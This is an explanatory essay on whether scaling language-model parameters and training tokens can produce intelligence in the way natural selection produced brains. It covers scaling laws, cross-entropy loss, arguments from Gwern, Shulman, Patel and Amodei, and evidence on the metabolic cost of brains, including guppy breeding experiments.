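# Training loss as selection pressure: whether more parameters and more training tokens can produce intelligence

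## What is being compared: training, evolution, models and brains

One argument for building larger AI models is that training a neural network resembles the evolution of animal brains. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Evolution is a blind search in which organisms vary and some leave more offspring than others. Over hundreds of millions of years, this was enough to produce human intelligence. Training is also a search, and each step adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss, which is the network's average error on its training data. In this analogy, the loss acts on the network much as selection pressure acts on a species, and the parameters correspond to the neurons in a brain. If developers keep adding parameters and training data and keep lowering the loss, the argument goes, intelligence should appear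 at some scale, because intelligence predicts the data best.

The usual objection starts from how rarely evolution has produced intelligence. The ancestors of every living species were under selection for as long as ours, yet nearly all living species have small brains. Neurons use energy that could otherwise go to muscle, fighting disease or producing offspring, and in most ways of life a slightly cleverer animal does not gain enough to make up for this, so selection seldom favours intelligence. Critics who apply this argument to AI expect training to lower the loss by whatever means require the fewest resources, and memorising facts and surface patterns may well require fewer than reasoning.

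The comparison is recent in its present form. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that strong neural networks are scaled-up weak ones, just as human brains are scaled-up primate brains. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cited evolution as evidence that brute-force search can produce intelligence. That December, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will scaling work?*, Patel presented the dispute over scaling as a debate between a fictional believer and sceptic. A year later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed a plot of brain mass against body mass in a conference talk on where AI training would go next.

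### How a language model learns

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens beforehand. Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*).

At each position in the text, the model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The average penalty over the text is the cross-entropy loss, which is what "training loss" means for a language model. The loss is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

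Suppose the text runs "the cat sat on the" and the next token is "mat". A model that assigned "mat" a probability of 1/8 has a loss of −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits on that token. The loss would be 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 0 bits at a probability of 1. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* describes this number as how many yes-or-no questions it would take to find the right token, since three questions can pick one item out of eight. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens would have a loss of 15 bits on every token. Training software usually takes natural logarithms, which give a smaller number for the same prediction. Two losses are comparable only when the unit, the tokenizer and the text all match.

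The model calculates the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and gradient descent adjusts them. It calculates whether raising each parameter slightly would increase or decrease the loss, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with new batches of text, hundreds of thousands of times for a large model. Van Duijn and colleagues estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustments. Total training compute C is therefore roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

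All of this describes pre-training, the first and largest phase, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as a proof or a piece of code, and a checking program or a second model scores the attempt. The update then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, while in reinforcement learning a long attempt may receive only a single score. A model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so reinforcement learning works best on a model that pre-training has already made fairly capable. The believer in the Dwarkesh Podcast debate imagines a model that completes a long proof once in a hundred tries. Rewarding that one success raises the rate to ten in a hundred, then to ninety, and the trainers move on to harder problems.

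Pre-training scores a model on how well it predicts text that people have written, whereas reinforcement learning scores it on the results it achieves, so a claim about what "training" favours may hold for only one of them.

### How natural selection works

Natural selection needs a population whose members differ and whose offspring inherit some of those differences. New variation comes from mutations, which are errors in copying genes and arise regardless of whether they help. Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring of an organism or of a genotype, a particular set of genes. A trait that systematically raises fitness spreads at the expense of its rivals, and selection pressure is that systematic difference in fitness.

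Given enough time, selection can spread a variant that gives only a small advantage. Suppose one individual in a thousand carries a variant, and carriers leave 1 percent more surviving offspring than everyone else. In a simple model without sex or luck, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and after about 700 generations half the population carries the variant. If the variant instead builds a larger brain, which adds 2 percent to the number of surviving offspring through better foraging but reduces it by 3 percent through the extra food it needs, the variant dies out even though its carriers are cleverer. Selection responds only to the net effect on fitness, which is the whole basis of the cost objection.

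Nor does selection look ahead. As Shulman put it to Patel, whatever leaves more surviving offspring in this generation becomes more common, and descendants a million years off have no influence on the matter. A lineage can reach large brains only by a path on which each enlargement roughly pays for itself at the time. (Chance can carry a mildly harmful variant some distance in a small population, but it is a poor way to build a complicated organ.)

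### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and sends an electrical pulse onward when their combined strength is high enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. Synapses vary in strength, and much of an animal's learning during its life consists of changes in those strengths. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses, somewhat more than a thousand per neuron. The synapse count is an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the neuron count is better measured, thanks largely to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei.

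Artificial neural networks borrow this layout loosely. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes a number on. Researchers use the number of parameters as a rough measure of a model's capacity, meaning how much it can learn or represent, and they use the number of neurons or synapses in the same way for brains. Whether they count neurons or synapses makes a large difference. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, which is twice the number of neurons in a human brain but less than a five-hundredth of the number of synapses.

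Animals change through two processes. Selection alters genes across generations, and experience alters synapses within a single life. A network in training changes through only one process, gradient descent. People who compare gradient descent to "evolution" sometimes mean selection alone and sometimes mean both processes.

### The scaling law and the compute-optimal rule

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters at the AI company DeepMind and fitted the final losses with

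L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the predicted loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because several words could often come next. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Both penalties shrink towards zero as N and D grow, while E stays constant. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

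Because the exponents are so small, halving the parameter penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as many tokens. Adding parameters cannot make up for limited data. Most large models of the time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, and with that much data the formula gives a loss of 1.94 even for an infinitely large model.

Since compute is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed amount of compute can add parameters only by training on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most additional compute to make models larger, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens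 per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the tokens. The published constants give a predicted loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, because Chinchilla's parameter penalty is 0.03 higher but its data penalty is 0.09 lower. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation the team ran.

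The original constants have since been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and that its constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Their own values (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35, β = 0.37) bring the ratio back to about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the original study were ambiguous by as much as 15.2 percent. They reran the fit under each reading and got a ratio near 20 every time.

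The formula is less reliable for forecasting the loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports tests that fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of larger ones. The errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The evidence is therefore better for the formula's advice on how to divide a budget than for the losses it predicts for models far larger than those used to fit it. Arguments that extend the curve until prediction reaches human level depend on those predicted losses.

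Developers now train far past 20 tokens per parameter anyway. The rule minimises the loss for a given training budget and leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer. Van Duijn and colleagues list the following figures:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
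| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |

LLaMA-3, from Meta, is not unusual. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) covers 257 base models, meaning models straight after pre-training. Among those that use all their parameters on every token, the median is 1,040 tokens per parameter for models of 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for models of 10 to 100 billion. So "scale" has meant different things at different times. GPT-3 and Gopher were large models trained on little text for their size, while many later models are small and trained on a great deal of text. Evidence that more tokens help does not necessarily show that more parameters help.

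### Two senses of "intelligence"

People in this debate use "intelligence" for two abilities. One is performing well on a wide range of tasks, regardless of how the system acquired its skill. The other is learning new tasks from a few examples or a little practice. The relevant quantity for this second ability is sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

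A system can have many skills and still be slow to acquire new ones. A model trained on most of the public internet could pass examinations in fifty subjects and still need thousands of rounds to learn an unfamiliar game that a child learns in an afternoon. Patel's sceptic gives the example of Einstein, whose intelligence lay in finding the theory of relativity. Knowing the finished theory made him better informed but no more intelligent. Natural selection has produced both inborn skills and the ability to acquire new ones. A spider builds a working web without being taught, while a human infant starts with very few skills and an unusual capacity to acquire them.

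People disagree about scale partly because they have different abilities in mind. A third position, besides the argument from evolution and the cost objection, is that scale adds skills without adding the ability to learn from little data. Someone with this view can accept every gain on every test and still deny that training has produced what evolution produced in humans. A believer in scale might answer that a system with enough skills has little left to learn, or that learning is itself a skill which a low enough loss requires. The scaling law cannot settle this disagreement, because L measures only how well a model predicts text. According to Interconnects, "scaling works" in the strict sense means that L keeps going down.

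## The case that scale yields intelligence

Believers in scale answer that good enough prediction requires intelligence. They reach this claim in four steps:

1. Lowering the loss takes a better model of whatever produced the text. To predict the next paragraph of *The Selfish Gene*, says the Believer in the Dwarkesh Podcast debate, a model has to understand the gene-centred view of evolution.
2. A model learns cheap regularities such as spelling first. Once it has them, only knowledge and reasoning can lower its loss further. Gwern's slogan for this, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, is "the last bits are deepest".
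3. The loss falls predictably as developers add parameters and training tokens.
4. With enough of both, a model therefore becomes intelligent. Gwern expects "ever more sophisticated behavior" to emerge, because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

### Why prediction might require understanding

Ilya Sutskever said in a 2023 interview (transcript on Metacast) that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation. A weather report depends on the weather, and an alibi depends on what the suspect did and what he hopes the police will believe. A predictor with some internal representation of those things should do better than one that has only counted words.

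The Believer also makes this point in terms of compression. A suitable coding program can store each token in about as many bits as the model's loss on it, so a lower loss means a smaller file. On this view, the best way to compress a physics textbook is to understand the physics. The Believer's evidence is that training on computer code makes a model better at reasoning in ordinary language, which would be odd if the model had learned only the surface patterns of code. The Skeptic replies, as in his Einstein example, that intelligence lies in finding the compression, and that gradient descent found it.

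The argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. Some texts contain the answers to hard problems, and a predictor could not get all of those answers right without solving the problems. But real models are imperfect, and it does not follow that each small improvement in prediction adds a little understanding. Gwern had the same doubt. He called the thesis "logically impeccable" but found it unconvincing because it resembled algorithms that solve AI on paper but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Training might have required more text than exists, or the models might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

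In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a 2024 conversation, the pseudonymous Gwern Branwen called GPT-3 the crucial test of scaling and said it changed his mind. If scaling were bogus, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 should have been unimpressive, but GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Branwen now thinks that intelligence is a search through a vast number of small programs, with no master algorithm behind them, and that a larger network searches more of them.

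### What the last fractions of a bit contain

Gwern describes roughly how the loss falls as a model learns English, measured in bits per character:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is a random guess |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and punctuation |
| under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
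| about 2 | Sentences that mean something |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | Human performance |

Most of the drop in training loss comes early, from kinds of learning nobody would call intelligent. By the end, even glaring mistakes add very little to the loss. A model that chose between "he" and "she" at random would have a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always chose correctly. Describing someone in a story as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

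Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a deduction, such as the final number in a physics exercise. A model that cannot make the deduction but narrows the answer to 32 equally likely numbers has a loss of log₂(32) = 5 bits on that token, while a model that can make it has a loss near zero. Averaged over all tokens, the difference is 5/10,000 = 0.0005 bits per token. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by a little under 0.1 bits per token, which could account for well over a hundred separate deductions that each lower the loss by this amount.

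Gwern sees the same pattern in human lives. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it. People differ in how they make rare decisions, and one bad decision out of millions can put someone in prison.

The arithmetic also supports the other side. Saving 0.05 bits on one token in a hundred, perhaps through slightly better guesses about commas, lowers the average by the same 0.0005 bits. According to the fitted formula, making Chinchilla a little over 1 percent larger would do the same. The loss curve therefore would not show whether the model had learned the deduction, and gradient descent will not favour the deduction while easier gains are available from predicting commas.

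Gwern argues that networks learn general methods once the easy gains from memorising run out. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition takes up, so memorising comes first. But there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers alone, and a network would run out of room before it memorised every sum on the internet. After enough examples, the most compact way to predict sums is to add. He thinks something similar explains how GPT-3 learned from examples in its input. Its training text contained so many slightly different tasks that a general way of picking up tasks took less space than learning each one separately.

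If he is right, parameters and tokens have to grow together, because a small model may lack the capacity for the general method and a large model can memorise a small dataset instead of learning the method. A large dataset also contains many instances of rare deductions. A deduction that matters once in 10,000 tokens comes up 140 million times in Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens.

### How far the loss has to fall

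Gwern asked how anyone could say that a model did not understand if it predicted every string of text as well as a person does. The Skeptic in the Dwarkesh Podcast debate objects that models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2023, when they were plainly less intelligent. A model can do better on average by knowing more names, dates and legal boilerplate, yet do worse than people wherever prediction takes thought. Gwern's argument works only if the model matches people on every string, which an average cannot show.

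The evidence that loss is predictable is stronger. The Believer points out that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance from models that had used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. Forecasting what a model with a given loss will be able to do is much harder. Gwern estimated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would bring its loss down from 1.73 to about 1.24. When asked what such a model could do, he answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did.

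His comparison with GPT-2 also mixes units. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it, but the 3.3 is in bits, while the formula behind GPT-3's 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In the same units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. The correction does not weaken his argument, because a smaller fall in loss accompanied the same jump in ability.

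The scale needed could be enormous. By extending curves it admits are "handwavy", the Skeptic estimates that training a model to write a scientific paper as well as a person would take 10³⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the compute-optimal rule, C = 6ND and D = 20N, so C = 120N². This gives about 30 quadrillion parameters and 600 quadrillion tokens, or roughly 100,000 times more text than the Skeptic thinks is available. The Believer expects models to generate much of the missing data themselves by attempting problems and training on their successes. He compares this to human prehistory, when people's brains and the language they used to teach each other developed together.

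It is also fair to ask whether a system trained to imitate people could ever surpass them. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever disputed that it could not. Someone could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and ability would do, and the model might extrapolate correctly even if no such person exists. (Sutskever has since changed his emphasis. In November 2025 he described his own company, SSI, to Patel as an "age of research company".)

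### Brains as larger models trained for longer

The biological half of the case comes mainly from Carl Shulman's 2023 interview with Patel. Since a blind search produced brains, Shulman treats evolution as something like an upper limit on how hard it can be to produce intelligence. He thinks it matters little that evolution may have been lucky on Earth and failed on countless other planets. Octopuses became fairly sophisticated on a separate branch of the evolutionary tree, and if the lucky event was the first cell or the first brain, AI developers do not have to repeat it.

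According to Shulman, humans differ from other primates mostly in how much compute they use for learning. The human brain is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and human childhood is longer. A larger brain performs more operations every second, as a larger model does on every token, and a longer childhood provides more seconds, as a longer training run provides more tokens. He cites neuron counts as evidence that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain with no fundamentally new part.

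Most animals could not sustain a large brain and a long period of learning, and one that grows slowly may die before it can use what it has learned. Shulman thinks language and technology allowed humans to overcome these limits. A child taught by people who know useful things gets more out of each hour of learning. Hunting and cooking then supply the energy for a larger brain, which makes teaching more worthwhile. Other primates discover tricks, such as fishing for termites with a stick, but they do not actively teach them and easily lose them. People can also lose skills if their group is small enough, as happened when the isolated population of Tasmania lost some of its fishing techniques.

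This history complicates the comparison with compute. If teaching made so much difference, humans had better training data as well as larger brains and longer childhoods. All three changed together, so we can't isolate the effect of any one by experiment. The scaling law suggests that size alone would have had a modest effect. If its exponent held for brains, tripling the number of parameters would reduce the parameter penalty by just under a third. Someone who accepts Gwern's point about the last bits can argue that this reduction is enough, while others will suspect that something besides size was responsible.

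Patel adds that primate brains had the right architecture. His Believer made this claim in 2023, and he repeated it in his own name in Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025). A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has fewer than twice as many neurons, whereas in primates and some birds the number of neurons grows in proportion to brain mass. Patel likens this to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which makes better use of additional scale than the earlier LSTM networks.

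Primates also lived in a niche that rewarded small gains in intelligence. They had hands that could use tools, eyes that supplied rich information, and clever companions to deal with. Birds had a comparable neural architecture but could not scale it up as primates did, because a bird whose brain is too heavy cannot fly.

For AI, Patel's version means that scale works only once someone has found a design that can exploit it. Gwern likewise says his hypothesis applies "once we find a scalable architecture". Developers can supply the niche by paying for more capable models. Only larger models can show whether the transformer will keep scaling all the way to human intelligence.

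### Are brains under-trained?

Patel asked Shulman whether animals have anything like the Chinchilla rule, with brain size in place of parameters and childhood in place of training data. Shulman replied that animals are "systematically way under trained", because the optimal education for a human-sized brain would last many millions of years. No animal lives that long, whereas a developer can extend a training run at a roughly proportional cost.

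If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, and each parameter needs 20 training tokens, fully training the brain would take 2 quadrillion tokens. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood. If each word counts as one token, the brain would need 10 million childhoods of words, or 180 million years at 18 years each. If this is right, human intelligence is what a badly under-trained network can do, and a fully trained artificial network of the same size should do far better.

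Several of the inputs are doubtful. One synapse may store more or less than one parameter, and an infant's brain, unlike a model, does not start with random connections. Words are also only part of what a child takes in, and Patel estimates that sight and the other senses would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion tokens per childhood, the brain would need 20,000 childhoods instead of 10 million. A network can also work with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter.

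Most importantly, the calculation assumes that a rule fitted to language models also applies to brains, and the formula gives reason to doubt that. For 100 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens, it predicts a loss of about 3.6 with either the original or the refitted constants, roughly the same as for a model of 70 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. Text from a model that small drifts off topic within a few sentences, while an eighteen-year-old can argue a case or learn a trade. Either brains follow a different law and Shulman's calculation fails, or they follow the same law and loss is a poor measure of intelligence. The second possibility is worse for the case that scale yields intelligence.

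Shulman accepts that brains are more efficient than present models, but expects better algorithms to close the gap. By 2026 Patel had concluded that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether". Gwern has moved towards a nearly opposite interpretation of the same numbers. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which he labels speculative, proposes that models can achieve true generalisation by having far more parameters than the data seem to require. If so, brains might work so well partly because they have so little data per synapse.

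### Compute as the common measure

In 2022 Jake Cannell, an essayist on AI and neuroscience, proposed that the intelligence of a brain or model is proportional to P = CT, where C is the number of operations it performs in each training cycle and T is the number of cycles. For a brain, C is roughly the number of synapses, so P is capacity multiplied by the length of training. He roughly estimated P at 10¹⁷ operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a thirty-year-old human. He gave a 75 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032.

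The formula usefully puts bees and language models on one scale, but it leaves out a lot. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla had nearly the same P, but Chinchilla was clearly better. Cannell handles such cases by assuming that developers divide their compute sensibly between capacity and data.

Recent models are a harder test of the formula. Patel's rough figures for leading models in 2026 are 5 trillion parameters and at least 10 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is at least 3 × 10²⁶ operations if a model uses every parameter on every token, or 3 × 10²⁵ if it uses a tenth of them. Both numbers exceed Cannell's figure for a person. Cannell allowed that human-level AI might need new algorithms as well as more compute, but with that allowance P no longer predicts when it will arrive.

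Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a broader version. Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview, asked him what the scaling hypothesis had become now that so much training was reinforcement learning. Amodei said that he still believed what he had written in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Clever techniques matter little, he had argued, and seven things matter a lot:

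- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two technical conditions, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the calculations numerically stable

The list includes breadth of data but not the number of parameters in its own right. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, and that GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to produce similar generalisation as developers move from mathematics competitions to a wider range of tasks, and says that performance on many such tasks already rises steadily with the logarithm of training time. Patel noted that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning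 comparable to the one for pre-training, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

Amodei also called it a "genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer. He tentatively suggested that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime, because a model starts from random numbers and has to acquire what people inherit. He guessed that the puzzle would not matter in practice.

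### How much of the case is empirical

Researchers have measured the fall in loss directly, and anyone with enough compute can repeat the measurement. Experiments can also test the order in which models learn things, including whether they start learning to reason once the easy gains run out. The link between prediction and understanding is partly a matter of logic, since researchers can deduce what a perfect predictor would need, but finding out what a particular model has learned at a particular loss requires tests. The claim that enough scale yields intelligence is a forecast, and it depends as much on the supply of data and the meaning of "intelligence" as on the loss curve.

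No accepted theory explains why scaling works. When the hosts of Limitless asked Patel about this in 2025, he said he had put the question to many AI researchers and concluded, "I don't think we understand." The research on primates did not settle it for him, because nobody knows why larger brains made humans so intelligent either. His Believer had answered this worry two years earlier by pointing out that engineers built steam engines about a century before physicists fully understood thermodynamics. That is a good reason to keep building larger models, but it does not help predict where the trend will stop. In 2023, Patel put the odds at 70 percent that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce artificial general intelligence by 2040, and at 30 percent that the Skeptic was right.

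## The objection that intelligence seldom repays its cost

Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, but only one lineage has written books and built engines. The objection is that intelligence rarely evolves because brains require so many resources, so strong pressure to lower the training loss need not produce intelligence either.

Carl Shulman agrees with the critics about biology, and told Patel that the extra fitness from a larger brain generally doesn't outweigh the drawbacks. He disagrees with them about whether a training run has the same drawbacks.

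### What a brain costs

An adult human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy, according to *From fossils to mind*. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello gives a lower estimate of 16 percent in *Brains and guts in human evolution*. In her example, a 65-kilogram man uses 90.6 watts at rest, and his brain uses 14.6 of them, or about 300 kilocalories a day. The brain of an average mammal of the same weight would use 3 watts.

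Neurons use most of this energy to send signals and to maintain the resting voltage that allows them to fire, so they use energy even when they are not firing. The burden is heaviest in childhood, when connections between neurons are forming fastest and the brain takes more than 60 percent of the energy the body uses at rest.

Shulman lists other ways an animal could use that energy. For most of history, infectious disease killed a large share of people, and it killed more during famines. Someone who needed 20 percent less food was more likely to live through a famine, and someone with a stronger immune system was more likely to survive an infection. The energy could also go to muscle, which even a hunter who plans well needs to throw a spear hard.

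Mutations also make intelligence harder to maintain. New ones arise in every generation, and some damage the brain while others weaken resistance to malaria. Selection removes mutations faster when they lower fitness more. If malaria kills more people than slightly poorer hunting does, the mutations that weaken resistance disappear sooner than those that impair the brain. Intelligence must therefore keep improving fitness just to stay at the same level.

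### How humans came to afford one

In 1995 Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis to explain why mammals with relatively large brains do not have relatively high resting metabolic rates. By their figures, a human at rest uses about as much energy as an average mammal of the same size. Some other part of the human body must therefore use less energy than usual, and they concluded by elimination that it was the gut. The heart, kidneys and liver cannot shrink much, because the rest of the body depends on the work they do. Muscle uses so little energy at rest that a man would have to replace 70 percent of it with inert tissue to compensate for his large brain.

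Compared with a typical primate of the same weight, a person has a brain 850 grams heavier and a gut 781 grams lighter. Based on the energy each tissue uses per gram, the larger brain needs about 9.5 watts more and the smaller gut about 9.5 watts less. Among 18 other primates, those with relatively large brains tended to have relatively small guts, with a correlation of −0.69. An animal can manage with a small gut only if its food is easy to digest, like ripe fruit, oily seeds or meat. Aiello therefore calls diet a "prime releaser," meaning that better food made a larger brain possible, while something else, such as life in larger groups, may have made it useful.

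Later data from other mammals did not show the same trade-off. Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler compared 100 mammal species in 2011, including 23 primates. After adjusting for fat-free body mass, they found no tendency for larger-brained species to have smaller guts or to have less of any other energy-hungry tissue they measured, but these species did carry less fat. Potts (2011), in *Big brains explained*, took this as evidence that a smaller gut had not freed the energy for the human brain. But Jack Baker of the University of New Mexico pointed out in Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* that the trade-off with fat does not hold among primates.

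Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 how long a primate would have to spend eating. In their model, the energy a primate gathers per hour grows with its body mass to the power 0.526, but the energy its body needs grows with roughly the 0.75 power. Doubling its mass therefore adds about 17 percent to its feeding time, and each extra neuron lengthens it further. A great ape that already eats for most of the day can support a very large body or very many neurons, but not both. They estimated that a human living on raw wild food would have to eat for more than nine hours a day, and suggested that cooking removed this limit by increasing the energy people got from their food.

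*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the model's assumption about how body size affects the energy an animal gathers. The 0.526 exponent came from ten living primates that eat mostly plants, whereas early humans probably ate more animal protein and fat. If body size does not determine the energy gathered per hour in this way, that energy depends on how efficiently the animal forages, and good foragers could have supported more neurons without fire.

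Direct measurements then undermined the puzzle that Aiello and Wheeler set out to solve. Researchers can measure an animal's total energy use by giving it water containing rare isotopes of hydrogen and oxygen and tracking how quickly each isotope leaves the body. *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* calls this the gold standard, and says that the older method of adding up resting metabolism and activity gave results that were essentially wrong. *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (2016), a study led by Herman Pontzer, compared humans with the great apes after adjusting for body size and physical activity. Humans used about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference came from a higher metabolic rate at rest. By Aiello's figures, the human brain uses about 300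 kilocalories a day, so the extra energy covers the brain's needs and leaves some for having more children.

Some fish also support large brains by using more energy overall. Mormyrids are African fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. In 1996 Göran Nilsson found that in one species, the elephantnose fish, the brain makes up about 3 percent of body mass and consumes about 60 percent of the oxygen. The share is so high partly because the rest of a cold-blooded body uses little oxygen. In 2016 Kimberley Sukhum and colleagues compared mormyrid species and found little sign that those with larger brains had smaller organs elsewhere. The larger-brained species used more oxygen at rest and coped less well when the water was low in oxygen.

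No single explanation seems to hold for all mammals. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* favours a different limit for apes and humans, the energy a mother can supply while her offspring's brain is growing.

On the expensive-tissue hypothesis, the body has a fixed amount of energy to use, so a larger brain has to take energy from something else. If Pontzer's measurements are the better guide, our ancestors supported larger brains partly by increasing the total energy they used, as an AI developer increases computing power by buying more chips. Other animals may then have small brains because their ways of life cannot supply the extra food.

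### Breeding animals for brains and for learning

Comparisons between species cannot show that a larger brain caused the drawbacks that accompany it, but breeding experiments come closer. For *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy* (2013), Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for larger and smaller brains. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* describes the procedure. The team started with three groups of 75 pairs and bred a large-brained and a small-brained line from each group. Because they could weigh a brain only after dissection, they let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents. They then bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length.

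After two generations, the lines differed in relative brain size by about 9 percent. Large-brained females did better in a test where they had to learn to tell two symbols from four to get food. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts, by about 20 percent in males and 8 percent in females, and produced about 19 percent fewer young in their first brood.

The evidence that larger brains improve learning is less secure than the evidence for their costs. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the inference from larger brains to better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. By the fifth generation, the lines differed by 15.4 percent in relative brain size and 11.9 percent in number of neurons. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size did not predict which strategy a fish used in a test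 of 96 females from the seventh generation, which had to relearn which choice brought food each time the experimenters reversed it.

Researchers later found other disadvantages in the same lines. Large-brained females grew more slowly when young. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, kept both kinds of fish in safe conditions and found that the large-brained ones had 22 percent shorter lives, although relative brain size differed by only 12 percent.

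Larger brains did help some fish avoid predators. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, put large- and small-brained guppies into six artificial streams with predatory pike cichlids and counted the survivors every week for five months. Large-brained females had 13.5 percent higher survival, while brain size made no detectable difference among males. In a later experiment, however, reported in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, the small females that survived had relatively smaller brains than fish kept away from predators, and the large ones had relatively larger brains.

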